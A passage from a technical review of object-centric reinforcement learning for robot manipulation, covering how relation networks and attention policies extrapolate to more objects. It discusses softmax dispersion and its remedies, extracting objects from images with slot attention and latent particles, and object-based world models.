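The linear network needed only one distractor in training to work at every count, but the full relation network needed two. A plausible reason is that the full network also compares distractors with one another. Training with one distractor includes every kind of pair that the linear network compares, but no pairs of distractors. There are 2 such ordered pairs with two distractors and 72 with nine.

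Leaving out most of the pairs only slightly reduced the linear network's performance on these tasks. The robot needs the position of its fingers relative to the cube. The linear network never compares the two directly, but its later layers can calculate this from their positions relative to the goal. If a finger is 4 cm to the left of the goal and the cube is 10 cm to the left, the finger must be 6 cm to the right of the cube. Relations between two cubes that don't involve a goal, such as one cube leaning on another, are harder to recover this way.

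The study's main limitation is that the robot only has to move one cube. Mambelli and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way can handle tasks with several cubes if it is given one cube and its target at a time. But their reward depended only on the chosen cube, so the policy was not penalized for pushing distractors aside. In a task with several cubes, the robot might push away a cube it had already delivered.

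Mattes and colleagues tried this kind of chaining with a skill trained on a single cube. A script chose the nearest cube whose goal was ready to receive it. In a stacking task, the skill completed 97% of episodes with one cube, 17% with two and none with three. It was trained without other cubes and received no information about them. A policy trained among distractors might do better, but nobody has tested this with the relation networks.

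### Why attention extrapolated in one study and not in the other

In Zhou and colleagues' pushing tests, attention did extrapolate from three cubes to six. The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied them one at a time.

Attention probably extrapolated well in one study and not the other because the two studies gave each cube its goal differently. Zhou and colleagues put the robot's state, the cube and the cube's own goal into a single vector, so every entity already contained what was needed to decide where that cube should go. In the other study, the goal was a separate entity, and attention had to find the one cube with the matching identifier among a growing number of others. The linear relation network avoids that search because g receives the goal along with each object, which makes it Deep Sets with the goal copied into every entity's vector. In both studies, a network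 that processed each object together with the goal and added up the results extrapolated well.

The extra cubes also had different roles in the two studies. Mambelli and colleagues' policy had to ignore every added cube, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so each one still received some weight. In Zhou and colleagues' task, the added cubes also had to be delivered, so a policy that gave some of its weight to any undelivered cube could still make progress.

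The attention networks differed. Zhou and colleagues used two standard transformer blocks, which add each entity's original vector back to the attention result and process the sum with a shared MLP. In the formula Mambelli and colleagues give for their baseline, the network passes on only the weighted averages, so a cube's features reach the action only through the attention weights. They searched more than 550 configurations without finding a meaningfully better one, but they varied training settings, vector lengths and the number of heads while keeping this structure. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that encoder but weaker evidence against attention in general.

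Pooling probably matters less, since both studies summed the entities' vectors. Mambelli and colleagues then normalised the sum, and their relation networks still extrapolated. Collisions also explain little, because when Zhou and colleagues turned collisions on, attention still extrapolated and often beat Deep Sets.

Attention also helped when tasks had to be done in order. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on two separate tasks, pushing two cubes to their goals and stacking one cube on another. They then tested it on episodes that combined the two, in which the robot had to push the lower cube into place before stacking the other on top. Without further training, the attention policy succeeded in 60% of episodes and the MLP in 5%.

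A theorem supports the more optimistic result under certain conditions. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (2024) proves that if a Q-function built on self-attention is nearly optimal for up to M objects, and its attention weights are also nearly optimal, then its error on M + k objects grows at most in proportion to k. This class of functions suits tasks where the robot repeats a similar procedure for each object, as in the pushing task. The bound does not guarantee success at any particular number of objects. It also assumes good attention weights, which Mambelli and colleagues' encoder may have lacked.

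The same paper reported that a transformer trained on three objects generalised to six. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) had taught an attention-based graph network to stack six blocks by training it on tasks with progressively more blocks. But Mattes and colleagues recently found the 2024 transformer hard to train on their simulated robot. With the same training budget as their own system, it completed 53% of stacking episodes and 20% of line-building episodes with one cube, and no episodes of either task with two.

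Mattes and colleagues also trained the relational network to imitate their single-cube skill. This raised its success on the line task to 82% with one cube and 37% with three, but it still completed no episodes with six, a count within its training range. They did not isolate the cause. The result shows that a relational network can be hard to train on precise manipulation, but it is not evidence about extrapolation, because the network never mastered the cube counts it was trained on.

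### When the count never changes

If the number of objects is fixed, attention may add computation without any benefit. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) built agents for Atari and other video games. A vision network extracted a vector for each important object, and the policy was trained inside a world model, a learned simulation of the game. They compared a policy that used attention over the objects with an MLP that took the concatenated input. They ran this comparison on Boxing, which has two objects, and Pong, which has three.

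The attention policy was no better than the MLP in either game, and in Pong it got stuck. Both policies took about equally long to learn to return the ball. Episodes grew longer over the first 50,000 steps because rallies lasted longer. The MLP then learned to score, which shortened its episodes, but the attention policy was slower to do this. Zhang and colleagues think attention overfits to behaviour learned early in training. They used the MLP in all their other experiments.

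This comparison covers only two games and one attention design, so it does not show that attention is generally worse when the number of objects is fixed. But attention has little advantage in these games. Pong always has two paddles and one ball, listed in the same order, so every input slot is filled during training and always describes the same object. An MLP can therefore learn the few comparisons it needs, such as the ball's height against the paddle's, directly from the concatenated input.

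## Why attention loses focus as objects are added

Softmax weights add up to 1 and are never exactly zero, so every object added to a scene, even an irrelevant one, takes some weight from the objects already there. Researchers call this effect dispersion. A policy trained on three cubes may put nearly all its attention on the cube it should push next, but when there are thirty cubes, it may act on an average of many cubes instead.

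### A limit on every weight

Suppose one entity's query gives the scores e₁ to e_N to N objects. Softmax, now with a temperature θ, turns them into weights:

wₖ = exp(eₖ/θ) / Σₗ exp(eₗ/θ)

The temperature θ is 1 in a standard attention layer, and a lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, derived a limit on these weights. Let every score lie between a and b, and call the difference δ = b − a the spread. The numerator is then at most exp(b/θ), and each of the N terms in the denominator is at least exp(a/θ), so

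wₖ ≤ exp(b/θ) / (N · exp(a/θ)) = (1/N) · exp(δ/θ)

Swapping a and b in these steps shows that wₖ is at least (1/N) · exp(−δ/θ). If δ and θ stay fixed as N grows, every weight tends to zero, including that of the one object that matters.

A deep network could escape this limit if its scores grew with the number of objects. Veličković and colleagues proved that a transformer cannot do this if its layers are continuous and its inputs come from a finite set, such as the vocabulary of a language model. A finite set of inputs fits inside a bounded region. Continuous layers map that region to another bounded region, and attention returns a weighted average, which stays within the region it averages over. The lengths of the queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, whatever N is. This puts a fixed maximum on the spread of the scores, so the limit applies to every attention head.

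Positions on a table are not a finite set, but the proof uses finiteness only to obtain a bounded region, which a table of fixed size also provides. The argument therefore applies to the cube robot too, unless the feature values grow with the number of objects, as coordinates do on a map that expands.

Dispersion only harms functions that Veličković and colleagues call sharp, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs however many there are, such as the maximum but not the average. For example, suppose a table holds one undelivered cube and N − 1 delivered cubes, and each cube is described only by its offset from its goal, which is zero for delivered cubes. As N grows, the weight of the undelivered cube tends to zero, and the attention output approaches the output for a table where every cube is delivered. Because the later layers are continuous, they eventually return the same action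 for both scenes, and that action is wrong for one of them.

### How many objects it takes

The size of the effect depends on the margin, meaning how far the relevant object's score lies above the others. If all the other objects have equal scores and the margin is g, the relevant object's weight at temperature 1 is exp(g) / (exp(g) + N − 1):

| Margin | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
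|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.600 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.451 | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.232 | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

With a margin of 5, the relevant object loses 15% of its weight when the number of objects grows from three to thirty. The proven limit on that weight, (1/N) · exp(5), doesn't restrict it until N reaches 149, because the limit is above 1 for smaller N. To keep a weight of 0.9, the margin has to be 2.9 with three objects, 3.8 with six, 5.6 with thirty and 9.1 with a thousand.

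Some, but not all, attention heads in trained networks reach such margins. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two versions of Google's language model Gemma and measured the spread in every attention head. It averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, with a range from 0.09 to 32.74. The margin cannot exceed the spread, so 5 is a high estimate for a typical head and a low one for the sharpest heads.

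Dispersion alone may therefore not explain why Mambelli and colleagues' attention policy, trained with three cubes, failed completely when they added a few more. If its attention covered the cubes, the three fingers and the goal, going from three cubes to six raised N from 7 to 10. The relevant object's weight would then fall from 0.961 to 0.943 with a margin of 5, and from 0.312 to 0.232 with a margin of 1. Neither drop looks large enough to cause that failure.

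### Finding the largest of many items

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on a task that requires selecting a single item. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and a small network with a single attention head had to predict the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384, averaging the results over ten training runs.

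Accuracy fell only slightly when the count doubled, from 98.6% at 16 items to 97.1% at 32. It then fell to 53.8% at 1,024 items, 22.6% at 4,096 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. Plots of the attention weights showed them concentrated on the largest item at the training size and spread more and more evenly as the count grew beyond it.

They also tried a repair called adaptive temperature, which changes only how a trained network uses its scores. The network first computes the weights at temperature 1 and measures their entropy, H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ, which is 0 when one object has all the weight and log N when all weights are equal. If H is above 0.5, a fitted formula converts it into a temperature below 1, and the network recomputes the weights. In the example with a margin of 5 and 100 objects, H is 2.5, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.45, and the relevant object's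 weight rises from 0.600 to 0.998.

Accuracy rose much less, by 3.9 percentage points at 1,024 items, 2.3 at 4,096 and 1.6 at 16,384. Sometimes a wrong item has the highest score, and no temperature changes the order of the scores. A moderately lower temperature can still raise the right item's weight, because it takes weight from the many items that score far below both. A temperature of zero would give all the weight to the wrong item, so they did not use it. They call adaptive temperature an ad hoc method that is still subject to their theorem.

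### Scaling the scores with the count

Since the margin has to grow with the logarithm of N, a network can multiply its scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaced each score e by (s · log N) · e, where s is a learned number. An object with margin g over equal rivals then has the weight

N^(sg) / (N^(sg) + N − 1)

If g is greater than 1/s, the weight tends to 1 as N grows. For s = 0.43 and a margin of g = 5, the weight is 0.841 with three objects, 0.940 with ten and 0.995 with a hundred. If all the scores lie within 1/s of one another, every weight still tends to 0, so the layer can also learn to spread its attention.

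Nakanishi trained language models on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Models with the scaled scores kept a low error up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model's error rose noticeably. Switching an already trained model to the scaled scores also helped, though less than training with them from the start.

The logarithm is not always the right multiplier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that the logarithm is the critical value in a simplified model, where a smaller multiplier makes all items alike and a larger one stops them from exchanging information. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the critical value depends on how many objects score close to the top one. Let n(t) be the number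 of objects within t of the highest score, including the top object. The critical multiplier is the largest value of log n(t) / t over all t. If every other object scores 5 below the top one, the critical multiplier is (log N)/5. It reaches the standard multiplier of 1 at about 148 objects, where the top object's weight is one half.

Now suppose that two other objects each score 1 below the relevant one, which gives the relevant object a weight of 0.576. Adding 27 objects that score 10 below it leaves the weight at 0.576, because they receive almost no attention. The critical multiplier stays at log 3 ≈ 1.1, while a rule based on log N would triple it as the number of objects grows from three to thirty. If a policy scores cubes by their nearness to the gripper, adding cubes at the far end of the table is almost harmless, but adding them around the gripper is not.

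Hayase and Karakida repeated the experiment that gave Nakanishi the idea of using the logarithm, and found that the learned multipliers fitted (log N) raised to a power of 0.4 to 0.5 better than log N. In a different language model, run beyond its training length, the best power of log N was between 2 and 2.5. A designer who uses a count-based multiplier should therefore tune its form.

### Weights of exactly zero

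Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can ignore objects completely. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used α-entmax, which for α = 1.5 computes

wₖ = (max(0, eₖ/2 − τ))²

The threshold τ is set so that the weights add up to 1, and an object whose score is below 2τ gets no weight. An object that leads equal rivals by 2 or more therefore receives all the weight at any N. With a smaller margin g, its weight falls towards g²/4 rather than zero as N grows, so a margin of 1 leaves it at least a quarter of the weight.

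They tested this on a recall task in which a network looks up stored values, after training it on sequences of 64 tokens. At 64 times that length, ordinary softmax still answered 97.8% of questions correctly, which also suggests that moderate growth need not cause failure. At 1,024 times, accuracy fell to 3.0% for softmax, 9.3% for plain α-entmax and 26.7% for Scalable-Softmax. A version of α-entmax that also learns how to rescale the scores with length reached 95.3%. On finding the largest item, this version stayed above 60% at 4,096 items. Every method scored zero on sorting at eight times the training length.

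### Attention at zero temperature

As the temperature approaches zero, softmax gives all the weight to the highest score. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found that taking this limit fixes only one of three failures that occur as inputs grow.

- **Dispersion.** He set the weights of a layer by hand to play the card game SET, where the layer must judge whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Perfect scores still failed when the temperature was fixed. A temperature tuned for 8 cards, which form 28 pairs, failed from 48 cards, which form 1,128. Reading the same scores at zero temperature gave no errors at any size.
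- **Resolution.** The gaps between the best candidates shrink until learned scores cannot separate them. With random priorities between 0 and 1, the two highest are 0.059 apart on average in a set of 16 and 0.00024 apart in a set of 4,096. When he trained the softmax network on the maximum task, each class of item acquired its own small offset, between 0.0019 and 0.0060 of the priority range. Such offsets rarely matter among 16 items, but they decide the ranking among thousands.
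- **Carried error.** Some networks apply one layer repeatedly and pass a vector of real numbers from each round to the next, so small errors accumulate. In a graph-search task, the right answer led the best wrong one by about 15 at the depths that occurred in training. Deeper in the graph, the lead fell to between 4.4 and −0.6, and a negative lead means a wrong answer.

The maximum task shows the effects of dispersion and resolution separately. At 4,096 items, Mohsenvand's softmax network scored 17.6%, and setting the temperature to zero with the same weights raised this only to 36.3%, because the offsets remained. He then trained a network that compared the priorities directly but counted the results softly. It scored 42%, but the same weights scored at least 99.96% at zero temperature, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the soft count had caused the errors.

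His full layer compares the input numbers directly and counts in whole numbers. In the maximum task, it counts how many other items have a higher priority than each item and picks the item with a count of zero. It passes on only yes-or-no results, such as whether one count is larger than another, and rebuilds its internal state from the input and these results in every round. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so training uses the exact test to compute the answer and the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the weights. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, the layer named the correct class for at least 99.95% of the test sets at each size, up to 16,384 items, in all ten training runs. Every error occurred on a set whose two highest priorities were equal in the computer's number format.

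The layer keeps a state for every pair of items and, for each pair, checks each possible third item. That takes 27 checks per channel per round for three objects and 27,000 for thirty. A designer also has to supply the numbers worth comparing, which for a robot might be distances or times to contact.

All these experiments on sharper attention used supervised tasks, in which training supplies the correct answer for every example, and none trained a policy. A policy has to learn from reward which object matters, and its actions affect what it observes next. Attention at zero temperature could also make control jerky, since the output jumps whenever two objects swap ranks, as it does with a list of nearest neighbours.

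The experiments suggest testing an attention policy that fails at a higher object count by multiplying its attention scores by 2, 4 and 8, without retraining. Mohsenvand did this with six trained SET layers whose accuracy had fallen to 72.0% on tables of 364 cards. Accuracy rose to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7% respectively, so dispersion was the cause. If a policy does not recover, its scores may rank the wrong object first, or the problem may be outside the attention layer.

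### A theorem that favours attention

The theorem in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, by which a Q-function's error grows at most linearly with the number of added objects, assumes that the optimal Q-function itself has the form of attention:

Q\*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ α\*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) · v\*(sⱼ, a) / Σⱼ α\*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) ]

Here sᵢ is the state of object i, a is the action, v\* gives a value to one object, and α\* is a positive number that plays the part of exp(score). The learned Q-function has the same form. For every count from 1 to M, it must be within ε of the optimal one, and its normalised weights must be within δ of the optimal weights. The symbol δ now stands for this error in the weights and no longer for the spread of the scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error with M + k objects is at most

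3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) · δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With M = 3, k = 2, a weight error of 0.01 and γ = 0.98, the value used in the paper's experiments, the second term is 17 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 8.5, and each further object adds 1.5. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. With a weight error of 0.06, the term would be 51, so the bound would no longer rule anything out.

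Even an error of 8.5 could easily reverse an agent's ranking of two actions, because delaying a steady reward of 1 by one step lowers the value only from 50 to 49.

The theorem also covers only k from 1 to M − 1, so training on up to three objects gives a guarantee for at most five. This limit comes from the proof, which handles an object's weight among M + k objects by splitting the scene into the M original objects and a second group, made up of the k new ones and the object in question. The accuracy assumption applies only to groups of at most M, so k + 1 cannot exceed M. Using more groups would cover larger scenes, but each extra group would add another δ to the possible error in every weight, and the total error would no longer grow in proportion to the number of objects.

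The learned function must also be accurate at every count up to M, including one, because a single-object scene determines v. The paper's robot policy was trained on exactly three cubes, which does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its average return fell roughly linearly between one and six cubes, the shape the theorem predicts, but six cubes is one more than the theorem covers.

A second version of the theorem replaces the assumption about accurate weights with the assumption that the values of any two objects differ by at least λ. For λ = 1 and the same M, k and γ, the bound allows an error of up to 3,403 times ε, so ε must be below about 0.015 for the bound to rule out any possible error. By contrast, the paper proves that if the optimal and learned Q-functions are both plain averages of one value per object, an error below ε at the training counts stays below ε at every count.

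These results are consistent with the proof of dispersion because they concern the gap between learned and optimal weights, whatever the size of the weights. Suppose α\* is 148 for the relevant object and 1 for each of the others. With a thousand objects, the optimal weight on the relevant object is only 0.129, and a network that has learned the same α\* makes no error. The theorem's assumption limits it to tasks in which the optimal value also disperses.

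Whether a task is of that kind depends partly on the reward. The paper's reward was based on the average distance between cubes and goals, so each cube's share shrinks as 1/N, which suits the assumed form. If the reward depends only on the cube farthest from its goal, a single undelivered cube determines it no matter how many others have been delivered. Dispersion then rules out the attention form at large N, whatever α\* the designer sets or training produces.

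## Getting a list of objects from an image

Set encoders, attention layers and relation networks all take a list of entities as input. A simulator already stores the position of every cube, so the list is easy to get, but a camera supplies only pixels. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels is 49,152 numbers, with no labels showing where one cube ends and the next begins.

One solution is to train a detector on images in which people have outlined every object, which takes a lot of manual work. Two other methods, slot attention and latent particles, need no labels. Both compress the image into a small set of short vectors and train a network to redraw the image from them. Since each vector can hold only a little information, giving every object its own vector is often the most efficient way to redraw the scene. But the training objective does not require this, and sometimes it does not happen.

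### Slot attention

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention in 2020. Here a slot is a vector inside the network that should come to describe one object. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, use a version for video. For a single image, the method works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells, each with a feature vector that includes its position.
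2. K slots start as random vectors.
3. Each slot computes a query and each cell computes a key and a value, which gives a score sᵢₖ for every cell i and slot k.
4. A softmax over the slots, not over the cells, turns the scores into weights wᵢₖ.
5. Each slot moves towards the weighted average of the cell values, Σᵢ wᵢₖvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢₖ. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, typically three times in all.
6. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, and the error in the redrawn image trains all the weights.

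The slots compete for cells in step 4. In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to 1 over the cells, so every slot could attend to the same red cube and none to the blue one. Here, each cell's weights add up to 1 over the slots, so one slot's share of a cell can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks.

Suppose a red cube covers two cells with value +1 and a blue cube covers two cells with value −1. Two slots start at 0.3 and −0.1, and the score is 2 × slot × cell. The first slot then gets 69% of each red cell and 31% of each blue one, so its new value is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, and the second slot's is −0.38. After another round the values are ±0.64, and after a third, ±0.86. The small random difference at the start has grown until each slot mostly describes one cube. Two slots that started at the same value would stay identical.

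The slots come out in no particular order, which does not affect a permutation-invariant policy. For video, designers usually initialize each frame's slots from the previous frame's slots, so that a slot tends to follow the same object.

### Latent particles

A latent particle is a small bundle of numbers attached to a point in the image. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar used this method in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*. Their image model gave each particle ten numbers: two for position, two for width and height, one for depth (which particle is in front), one for transparency, and four for appearance. With 24 particles, an image became 240 numbers. The model learns in four steps:

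1. A small network looks at each patch of the image and proposes a point there, by averaging positions with more weight on places that produce a strong response.
2. An encoder places the particles. A penalty in the training loss keeps every particle near some proposal and every proposal near some particle.
3. The encoder crops a small square around each particle and compresses it into the four appearance numbers.
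4. A decoder draws each particle as a small partly transparent picture and layers the pictures by depth over a background. As with slots, the error in the redrawn image trains the whole model.

Unneeded particles become transparent, and the policy can mask them. A particle doesn't have to represent a whole object. Single images don't show that the parts of a robot arm move together, so the policy has to learn which particles belong to the arm.

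### When there are more objects than slots

In both methods, the designer chooses the number of vectors in advance. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) sets it to the largest number of objects that can appear in an image. This is the same decision as choosing a maximum count for zero padding, and extra vectors require more computation.

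Suppose the image model has seven slots and ten cubes are on the table. The background usually takes one slot, so at least four cubes cannot have their own and must share a slot or be left off the list. A transformer policy could process eleven vectors, but it receives only seven, so the observation encoding is again fixed in size, this time by the image model rather than the policy.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how having too few slots affects accuracy on a task without a robot, answering questions about rendered scenes of three to six objects. In the easiest setting, the larger question-answering network answered 82.5% of questions correctly with seven slots, enough for six objects and the background. Accuracy fell to 71.9% with five slots and rose slightly, to 85.7%, with eleven.

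A slot model can put two objects in one slot even when it has enough slots for both. Haramati and colleagues also tried slot attention with ten slots. With one cube, it worked as well as particles, but with two cubes the image model often put both in the same slot. The policy then learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, and its success rate was about 0%. They suspect that this was the best available behaviour, since the shared slot gave only one position for two cubes. Several training runs failed to produce a model that separated the cubes reliably. Using many particles, each with only four numbers to describe appearance, avoided the problem because a single particle could not describe two cubes.

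A policy failure looks different, because the list is correct and the action is wrong. The list can be checked without running the policy:

- Draw each slot's weights, or each particle's position, over the camera image and count the cubes that have a vector of their own.
- Redraw the image from the vectors and look for missing, merged or recoloured cubes.
- In a simulator, train a small network to read each cube's true position from the vectors, and compare its error at the old and new counts.

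The robot's behaviour can also help identify a shortage of slots. Failures start when the objects outnumber the slots, and the robot may ignore a cube or aim between two cubes. Slot attention can run with a larger K without retraining because every slot uses the same weights. If a larger K restores the missing cubes and the policy recovers, the shortage caused the failures. If every cube has an accurate vector and the robot still chooses badly, the tests for the policy apply.

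Image models can also make errors when the number of objects is familiar. When Haramati and colleagues used cube colours that their image model had not been trained on, it redrew brown cubes as green and orange ones as yellow. Two different cubes could then look the same to the policy, or a cube could look different from its own goal. The policy succeeded with three cubes 55% of the time, compared with 92% with the usual colours. Making the cubes ten times heavier, which leaves the image unchanged, lowered success only to 88%.

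### Pushing cubes from camera images

In their main experiment, Haramati and colleagues tested whether a policy could handle more cubes when it had to find them in images. Two fixed cameras showed a simulated arm and a table of differently coloured cubes, and a second pair of images showed where each cube should go. The image model turned each picture into particles. The policy was a transformer that first applied attention among the particles of the current scene, then used attention to match them with particles in the goal images. The method had no hand-written step for pairing cubes with their goals or matching the two camera views.

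The policy was trained on three cubes, with colours drawn from six options, and tested on one to six cubes without further training. The table gives averages over 400 episodes. The fourth column shows what the success rate would be if each cube succeeded or failed independently.

| Cubes | Every cube at its goal | Average share of cubes at their goals | Share raised to the power N | Average return |
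|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | −0.162 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 96.2% | −0.154 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83.6% | −0.175 |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% | 69.2% | −0.213 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% | 51.6% | −0.245 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% | 31.8% | −0.294 |

The return, which is the negative average distance between cubes and goals, barely changed up to three cubes, then fell roughly linearly, by 0.03 to 0.05 for each added cube. Whole-task success fell much faster, partly because more cubes give more chances to fail. If each cube had kept its 94.2% chance of being delivered, success with six would still have been 70%. About 14 of the 44 points lost between three cubes and six come from this compounding, and about 30 come from the policy delivering a smaller share of the cubes.

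Training on fewer cubes worked much worse. After training on two cubes, the cube farthest from its goal ended an average of 0.024 simulator units away in tests with two cubes and 0.091 away in tests with three. After training on one cube, the average distance rose from 0.017 with one cube to 0.256 with two.

Only the policy had to extrapolate in this test, because Haramati and colleagues had trained the image model on 600,000 pictures of scenes with six cubes, taken while the arm moved at random. The result shows that a policy can extrapolate when its image model has already been trained on crowded scenes. The test did not check whether an image model trained on three cubes would find six.

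The experiment also cannot show how much of the loss came from errors in the particles. A policy that read the true positions would be the natural reference. One was trained on three cubes and succeeded in 98% of episodes, against 92% for the image version with fixed colours. But it could not accept a fourth cube, because its input labelled each cube with a one-hot code of length N. The image version avoided that limit because colour identified the cubes.

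The paper's claim of generalisation to more than ten objects is based on a different task. Haramati and colleagues trained a policy on one red, one green and one blue cube, then gave it a goal image with three cubes and a table with twelve, four of each colour. The arm gathered each colour around the matching goal. The image model also had to extrapolate, from six cubes to twelve. The paper shows the result only in pictures and videos, without a success rate, and gathering cubes near a point is easier than placing each one exactly. Each image has only 24 particles, so twelve cubes leave at most twelve for the arm, and a few more cubes could use those up.

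In all these tests, the simulator calculated the reward from the cubes' true positions, which a real robot would not have. When the researchers instead calculated it from the particles, by pairing particles that looked alike and measuring the distance between them, the success rate with three cubes, the number used in training, fell to 58%. They blame noisy particles and cubes hidden from a camera.

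### Object lists against other image features

Policies can also read an image without dividing it into objects. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, using small tasks with coloured shapes and varying the number of objects. Their best object-based model was SLATE, which combines slot attention with a transformer decoder. They pre-trained it on images, then trained a transformer policy on its slots with PPO. They mainly compared it with a plain convolutional network that was trained together with the policy and turned the whole image into one vector.

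When the agent had to reach a blue square and avoid the other shapes, the slot and convolutional policies, both trained with three distractors, each succeeded in 91% of episodes with five. In a harder version, where the agent pushed the square to a target area, going from two distractors to three lowered success from 75% to 70% with slots and from 71% to 69% without them. The convolutional network lost little because the agent only needed to find one familiar target.

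Slots made a large difference when the agent had to find the odd one out, such as the only triangle among squares. With the same number of shapes as in training, SLATE succeeded in 98% of episodes and the convolutional network in 23%. The slot policies also kept most of their performance as the number of shapes grew.

Performance also depends on the network that reads the slots. On the odd-one-out task in which a single property differs, a Deep Sets policy reached 88% from the true object list but 51% from SLATE's slots, while a transformer reached 98% from the same slots. A learned list is therefore harder to use than a true one, and a pooling method that works on simulator states may fail on slots. For the pushing task, Yoon and colleagues used an MLP for the reference policy that read true states, and because its encoding was fixed, they could not run it with a different number of objects.

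SLATE was the best model overall for control, even though it divided the scenes into objects less accurately than the other three slot models and reconstructed the scenes less well than most. A designer should therefore compare image models by the success of the policies trained on them rather than by image quality scores.

### Tests that change only how things look

Two newer comparisons are often relevant to the same choice, but neither changes the number of objects between training and testing. Chapin and colleagues trained a simulated arm to imitate 2,000 expert demonstrations per task. They compared slots with R3M, an image model pretrained for robots, and DINO, a general-purpose one. The tests changed the distractors' colour or size, or the background colour.

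In a task of pushing a red cube to a target, R3M succeeded in 88% of episodes and the slot model in 69%. When the distractors had new colours, R3M's success rate fell to 26% and the slot model's to 55%. In a task of picking up the cube and holding it at a set position, the slot model succeeded in 56% of episodes and the other two models never did. No model could place the cube in a bin. Chapin and colleagues trained the slot model on images from these same tasks, whereas the other two were pretrained on other data, so familiarity with the scenes may explain some of the slot model's advantage.

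In a more tightly controlled comparison, Kapl and colleagues compared dense features, which keep one vector for each patch of the image, with slots. They kept every scene at three to six objects and tested combinations of properties left out of training, such as a known shape and a known material that had never appeared together. The question-answering network received either 256 dense feature vectors or 7 slots made from the same image model.

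With a small question-answering network, slots were better than dense features in eight of nine settings, by up to 12.3 percentage points. With a larger network, dense features were better in the easier settings, where training had covered more combinations, and slots were equal or slightly better in the hardest. On the easy version of one dataset, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation as slots to match them, and about three times as much to score 3.5 points higher. These figures exclude the image model's computation. The number of patches does not depend on the number of objects, so dense features cannot run out of slots, but Kapl and colleagues did not test whether this helps when there are more objects.

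Even with a perfect list of objects, the network that reads it can make errors. Given the true properties of every object, one such network correctly answered 99% of the questions about new combinations after varied training, but only 76% after the least varied training.

### World models made of objects

A world model can use the list to predict what each object will do next. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses slot attention on top of a ready-made vision model. It separates what stays constant about each object, such as its colour, from what changes, such as its position. It then predicts the changing part d of object i as

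dᵢ′ = f_self(i) + Σⱼ f_inter(i, j), over the objects j that currently affect i

This is a round of message passing, so it works for any number of objects. One policy chooses which two objects should interact next, for example the gripper and a cube, and another carries out the interaction.

The developers trained the system on three objects in a simulated robot task and tested it on six and eight without changing the world model. The table compares its success rates with those of Haramati and colleagues' transformer and two world models that do not divide the scene into objects.

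| System | 3 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive world model | 93% | 81% | 70% |
| Haramati and colleagues' transformer | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2 (no objects) | 97% | 62% | 53% |
| Dreamer-V3 (no objects) | 96% | 54% | 44% |

The systems without an object list did slightly better with the number of objects used in training and much worse with more, which is good evidence that an object list helps with extrapolation. The evidence for modelling interactions explicitly is weaker. The system that does so beat the transformer by 4 points with six objects and 8 with eight, but its results on other generalisation tests varied by 5 to 14 points between runs. The transformer's 77% with six objects cannot be compared with the 40% in the cube-pushing study, because the tasks differ.

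The image model uses two more slots than there are objects (five for three objects, ten for eight), so someone has to specify the number of objects in advance. In a separate test with simple shapes, its error in predicting which objects affect one another rose from 0.12 with four objects to 0.32 with ten, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

Object-based world models do not always outperform other models when the number of objects is fixed. Vakhitov and colleagues combined slots and a graph network with a planner that searches through possible future actions. On two simulated robot tasks, their system performed about as well as the same planner without object representations. They did not test it with other numbers of objects.

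## Choosing and acting when the number of objects varies

A policy that can take any number of objects as input may still be unable to act on all of them. Suppose each action means "deliver cube i" and the output layer has nine rows of weights, one per cube, so it returns nine scores. Adding a tenth cube to the input can change all nine scores, but no action delivers that cube.

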